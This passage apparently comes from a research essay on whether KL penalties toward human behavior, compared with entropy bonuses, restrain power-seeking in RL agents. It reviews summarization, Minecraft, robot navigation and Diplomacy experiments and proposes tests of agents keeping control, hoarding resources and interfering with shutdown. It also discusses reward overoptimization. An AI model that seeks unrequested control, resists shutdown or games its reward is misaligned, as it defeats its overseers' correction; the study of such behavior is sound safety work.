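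Developers of agents now worry more about the gap between the model being updated and the slightly older copy that generated its training samples. They limit this gap by ignoring updates on tokens where the two disagree too much. This stabilizes training but, like resetting the reference, doesn't keep the model close to human behavior.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, show why a KL penalty can impede learning. They trained a small language model to add numbers with up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to depart from what it had learned, but an ordinary KL penalty kept pulling the probabilities of those tokens back toward their old values. The model learned much better when they reduced the penalty wherever the reference model was uncertain.

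That remedy would weaken the KL penalty toward human behavior wherever people's choices vary. In the handover example, people who keep control choose almost evenly among the eight continuations, so the remedy nearly removes the penalty for always taking the rewarded one. If we start with β = 1, scale it at each step by Vassoyan and colleagues' measure of certainty, and include the penalty in the return, the agent keeps control 78% of the time instead of 13%.

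A policy fine-tuned without the KL penalty can still stay close to its starting policy. *Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot navigation policy learned by imitation performed better when fine-tuned with β set to 0, but the fine-tuning updated only about 7% of its parameters and limited the size of each update. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that even without such restrictions, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favors solutions close to the original policy in KL divergence. This preference applies only among policies that solve the task, so if every high-scoring solution involves keeping control, the one closest to human behavior will keep control too.

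## What experiments comparing the two terms show

A fair comparison of entropy bonuses and KL penalties has to start every agent from the same weights, because a policy can stay near its starting point without any penalty. The best-known experiments, in text summarization, Minecraft and the board game Diplomacy, don't all do this. They also measured task performance, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a KL penalty toward human behavior reduces power-seeking or redirects it.

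### Summarizing posts with Pythia

Çağatan and Akgün (2025) made the most direct comparison for language models in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained two open Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. In one set of runs, the reward was a learned preference score minus a KL penalty toward the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example summaries. In the other, an entropy bonus replaced the penalty. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' summaries with the dataset's reference summaries.

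At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the smaller model's good runs with the KL penalty beat the reference summaries 50–55% of the time, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. With the entropy bonus, every run at that learning rate overoptimized at every coefficient tested, meaning that the model learned to raise its preference score at the expense of the quality the score was supposed to measure.

Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ raised win rates with the entropy bonus to around 50%, but a control run with the coefficient set to zero did about as well, so the improvement came from the smaller updates. With the larger model, no run with the bonus beat the model's own starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the KL penalty still worked at a rate 20 times higher and for the same number of steps.

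When the actions are tokens, an entropy bonus treats every token in the vocabulary as an option, including those that make no sense in context. Suppose that ten tokens would make sense at some point in a summary, out of a vocabulary of 50,000, roughly the size of Pythia's. An agent with no reward but the bonus would choose one of those ten once in 5,000 tries on average. For the agent to choose one of them half the time, each would have to be worth 8.5α more than a nonsensical token.

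The two terms then have opposite effects. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly among the ten sensible tokens, apart from 0.01% in total for all the others. If an agent moves 10% of its probability to those others, the entropy bonus raises its reward by 1.17α and the KL penalty lowers it by 0.60β. The coefficients in real training are small, but the effects can add up over the many tokens of a summary, and one stray token can make another more likely.

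The measurements are consistent with this. The entropy bonus shrank and stabilized in the successful runs and grew in the overoptimized ones. This alone doesn't show that the bonus caused the problem, because a model that is degrading for some other reason may also become more random. Better evidence comes from runs in which Çağatan and Akgün penalized entropy instead of rewarding it. The smaller model then trained well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with the bonus had always failed. With the larger model, however, the penalty either stalled learning or failed to prevent overoptimization.

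The experiments also tracked how far each model moved from its reference. With a well-tuned KL penalty, the divergence rose at first and then grew very slowly. With the entropy bonus, it grew almost linearly throughout. The two sizes of model ended at nearly the same divergence, yet only the larger one collapsed, so divergence alone didn't determine the harm. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee a good result either. One penalized run overoptimized although it differed from a successful run only in its coefficient, and each model needed its own setting.

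Part of the trouble may come from how the algorithm carries out the updates. Policy updates kept getting larger in the entropy runs but stayed stable in size in the KL-penalized runs, even the one that overoptimized. Tightening the algorithm's limit on step size from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 didn't help.

The experiment can't show what happens when one choice opens more options than another, because a language model has the same vocabulary at every step. Writing a summary also gives the model nothing to control. Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus by the length of the summary, which removes the direct gain from writing more (the equivalent of the survival effects in simple control tasks). Because the vocabulary is fixed, this bonus differs only by a constant from a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, if that penalty is also divided by length. They were in effect comparing a uniform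 reference with one fine-tuned on example summaries, and the result supports using an informative reference.

The result seems to depend on the model generating its own training samples. SimPO, a popular method that learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers without a reference model, optimizes the same length-adjusted entropy objective and works well. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and a required margin between the two answers partly substitute for a reference model. They also tried and failed to reproduce the benefits that Huang and colleagues reported for a χ² penalty on such data.

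### Minecraft from human video

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. They first built a human-imitation policy from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so they inferred the actions using a second model trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded play by contractors.

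The agent then trained with reinforcement learning and received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It had ten minutes, while proficient players usually need more than 20 to make this tool. One version started from the general imitation policy, and others started from a copy trained further on videos of the early game.

| Starting weights | Extra term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Entropy bonus | Almost no reward; a few sticks, and never a reliable supply of logs |
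| General imitation policy | KL loss | Reward of about 13; reached iron ore and furnaces but could not smelt iron |
| Early-game imitation policy | KL loss | Reward of about 25; iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |
| Early-game imitation policy | None | Stalled after 100,000 episodes; logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

People asked to make a diamond pickaxe got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15% and the diamond pickaxe in 12%.

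The agents in the first and third rows had different starting points as well as different terms, so the far better results with the KL loss can't be attributed to the loss alone. Even while facing a tree, an agent has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. If it presses the button at random half the time, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. An agent that starts from human video can already chop wood.

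The last two rows are the fairer test, since both agents started from the same weights. Without the KL loss, the agent ended up with only the four items that its starting policy could already obtain. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning from the rewards for earlier ones. The two runs also differed in learning rate. At the standard rate, the agent without the KL loss didn't learn to collect logs at all, so Baker and colleagues used the best of five rates they tried, which was about seven times lower. Each result comes from a single training run. No agent combined the pretrained weights with an entropy bonus, so the pair compares using the KL loss with using neither term.

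The KL loss also constrained the agent less than the penalty analyzed in earlier sections. The human policy was the first argument of the divergence, so the loss did little to discourage actions people rarely take, and it was a separate loss instead of part of the return. Its coefficient started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, ending near 0.027. Baker and colleagues chose this schedule so that the agent could eventually maximize the reward however far it had to move from human play.

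Still, the experiment shows that a penalty toward human behavior can help an agent acquire more resources when they are hard to get, by preserving the skills people use to get them. The formulas for optimal policies leave out this effect. At the optimum, an agent without the penalty earns at least as much reward as one with it. But in training, the agent without the KL loss never got near its optimum, and it acquired far fewer resources than the agent with the loss.

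This isn't evidence of power-seeking, because the designers rewarded every item. It is slightly more relevant that the agent rarely collected spare logs. The designers rewarded three more logs than the recipes needed, since extra logs can serve as fuel or become sticks or another crafting table. Neither term could have taught the agent to avoid death because of its effect on later bonuses or penalties, since death didn't end the episode. A player who died dropped everything, reappeared nearby, and continued until the episode reached its fixed length.

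### A closer match in robot navigation

A later experiment fills some of the gaps in the Minecraft comparison. In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to find objects such as a bed or a plant in unfamiliar houses. They started with a policy that imitated 20,000 human demonstrations, then fine-tuned it in several ways, rewarding it only for success.

| Training | Success in unfamiliar houses |
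|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 53.6% |
| PPO with a KL loss in place of its entropy term | 59.7% |
| PPO without a KL loss, after first training the value function | 61.9% |

From the same starting weights, replacing the entropy term with the Minecraft agent's KL loss added about six percentage points. The method in the last row worked slightly better than the KL loss, which changes the interpretation of that gain. Imitation teaches a policy how to act but not how good each situation is, so reinforcement learning begins with a useless value function, and its early updates can ruin the policy. Ramrakhya and colleagues avoided this by training the value function alone at first, then phasing in changes to the policy.

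The KL loss may therefore have helped mostly by limiting the damage from bad early estimates. Its coefficient fell by 0.5% after each update, so less than 1% of it remained after 1,000 updates. At the batch size used, that point came within the first 3% of training. Baker and colleagues suspected a similar benefit in Minecraft, where the KL loss allowed a higher learning rate by preventing large changes before the value function was ready.

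The comparison is imperfect because the runs set up the value function differently. The list of training settings also omits the weight on PPO's entropy term, which may have been too small to matter. The robot always had the same six actions, so the bonus couldn't reward it for reaching places where more were available.

Another experiment, by Ramrakhya and colleagues, tested how much the starting policy matters by itself. They chose three imitation policies that each succeeded about 48% of the time in the training houses. One had learned from people, one from an automatic exploration routine and one from shortest paths. After identical fine-tuning with no KL loss, their success rates in unfamiliar houses were 66.1%, 51.3% and 43.6%, respectively. The human demonstrations therefore influenced the final agent even though no penalty kept it close to them.

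### Territory in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is the closest of these tasks to a contest for power. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers, and holding 18 wins the game. Everyone moves at once, and a player can seldom win without help. In the version researchers used, players can't talk, so they have to signal cooperation through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is their center count squared, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. The average score is 1/7, or 14.3%.

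*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced piKL, a method that looks one turn ahead and weighs expected score against KL divergence from a human-imitation policy. The penalty weight, λ, corresponds to β. The researchers measured how human the play was by checking how often the program's most likely order for a unit matched the order a person had given.

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation policy did but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At λ = 0.001, it outscored unpenalized search by about 5% and predicted people's orders about 6% better. Against a mixed pool of programs, it averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for unpenalized search and 7.9% for the imitation policy. The first two averages each have a standard error of 0.7 points, so the advantage over unpenalized search is suggestive at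 best.

At a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, raising a move's expected score by one percentage point multiplies its odds relative to the alternatives by only about 1.1. At λ = 0.001, the same increase multiplies them by about 22,000, so the lighter penalty mostly affects the choice between moves of nearly equal value.

A modest amount of reward-seeking can make an imitation policy play more like people. The same researchers added penalized search to a chess model that imitates strong amateur players. At one setting, it won 88% of its games against the model without search, and its accuracy at predicting those players' moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. This can happen because people plan, and a policy that only imitates their moves plans less well than they do.

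*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL to training through self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, modeled players using randomly drawn values of λ, on the assumption that they differ in how closely they follow human habits. It chose its own moves with a very light penalty of λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. The High and Low versions differ in the lighter of the two penalties used in training, which was 0.01 for High and 0.0001 for Low.

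The researchers entered both versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The other two programs were DORA, which learned entirely from playing itself, and BRBot, which learned to exploit opponents who play like the imitation policy.

| Program | Average score against other programs | Average score against people | Rank among 43 regular players |
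|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranks come from ratings that adjust for opponents' strength. The scores against people have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus better than the best humans or clearly separate it from BRBot.

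Starting from human play wasn't enough to keep an agent's play humanlike. Another program, DNVI, began self-play with networks trained on human games but had no KL penalty. Its predictions of human moves got worse during training, as DORA's did, and it scored 15% against the other programs. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, improved its score greatly while its predictions stayed accurate.

This is what the relocation view predicts. The anchored agents took more territory than the imitation policy did, and they used methods that people recognize, including being a good ally. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

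The piKL experiments also give some support to the reduction view. Agents with the heavier penalty won less territory than agents with the light one, and pure imitation agents won the least. A designer who wants an agent to take less can raise λ, but the agent will play worse.

But experiments in Diplomacy can't settle which of the two views is right, because territory is itself the goal. An agent rewarded for supply centers would take them even if it had no general tendency to seek power. These experiments can show how a penalty changes the way an agent pursues control that its designers asked for, but not whether the penalty makes it pursue control that nobody asked for.

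Other features of the experiments favor human-like play. Gaining territory in Diplomacy depends on coordinating with others, so following human conventions earns points when the other players are people or programs that imitate them. DORA does very well among copies of itself, where different conventions work. The piKL researchers also limited every search, with or without a penalty, to at most 30 actions that were likely under the human-imitation policy. Even their unpenalized program therefore chose among human-like actions, so the comparison probably understates how much an unrestricted program would depart from human play. No player in these tournaments used an entropy bonus. The piKL researchers note that a uniform reference would lead to a standard model of noisy players, but they tried it only in a small game about dividing coins among battlefields.

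### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would give every agent the same task, starting weights and reward, and vary only the extra term. It would reward them for something other than control, in a setting where control helps them earn that reward. The two-route version of the handover example, in which people keep control 5% of the time by a familiar or an unfamiliar route, gives predictions for such a test. The table assumes coefficients of 1 and agents trained until they reach their best policy.

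| Extra term | Familiar route | Unfamiliar route | Control in total | Control in total, all rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Depends on training | Depends on training | 100% | 5% |
| Entropy bonus | 49.1% | 49.1% | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| Normalized uniform penalty | 43.6% | 43.6% | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| KL penalty toward people | 24.2% | 2.0% | 26.2% | 5.0% |

The zero-reward column is the cleanest test of whether a term creates a preference for options. Training doesn't change an agent that has neither a reward nor an extra term, so that agent keeps the human rate it started with.

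In the first row, the agent with no extra term has no theoretical reason to prefer one route to the other. But if it starts from human weights, it will find rewards far more often by the familiar route, where people usually succeed, so training will probably settle on that route even without a penalty. An experimenter who tested only the penalized agent would attribute to the penalty a shift that the starting weights had caused. The navigation results show that this is a realistic concern.

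To separate the effect of the KL penalty from the effect of starting with weights trained on human behavior, some agents should start from those weights without the penalty, and others from random weights with it. If penalized agents end up on the familiar route from both starting points, and unpenalized agents sometimes leave it, the penalty is responsible. The random-start test needs a simpler task than Minecraft, where those agents might never make progress.

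The choice of coefficients also affects the results. Even when α equals β, the two terms can reduce the agent's reward by very different amounts. In the example, the agent with an entropy bonus earns an average reward of 2.18 at α = 1, while the agent with the KL penalty earns only 0.70 at β = 1. Lowering β to about 0.58 lets the second agent earn 2.18 as well, but it then keeps control 74% of the time, so most of its apparent restraint disappears. Its use of the unfamiliar route stays at 0.8%, compared with 49% for the agent with the bonus. At least in this example, matching the rewards weakens the reduction much more than the redirection. An experiment should therefore test a range of coefficients and compare agents that do the task equally well.

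Experiments should also tune the learning rate separately for each version, prepare each value function in the same way, and train each version several times. The KL penalty should have the agent's policy as its first argument, count toward the return, and keep a fixed coefficient, since using a loss that reverses the order of the policies or shrinks during training would test something else.

Researchers would then have to measure an agent's control separately from its success at the task. They could measure how many resources it holds beyond what the task requires, how often it returns permissions when asked, and whether it interferes with being switched off. For the shutdown test, they could give the agent either one or eight actions in the off state, none of which has any effect. If the agent has no other reward and the human-imitation policy handles shutdown the same way in both cases,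 the number of actions should affect its behavior only under the entropy bonus.

Deciding which routes are typical of humans is harder. The reference policy's probabilities are a convenient measure, but the penalty uses them too, and Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher example shows that a model can assign a fairly high probability to an action people would almost never take. Records of people doing the same task would provide an independent check.

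Experiments could build on existing tasks, such as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, which have official procedures and shortcuts. The game Diplomacy would need only a different reward, such as one for holding a named province on the last turn. The number of other supply centers an agent captured along the way would then measure how much territory it took as a means to that goal, and its moves would show whether it captured them as a person would.
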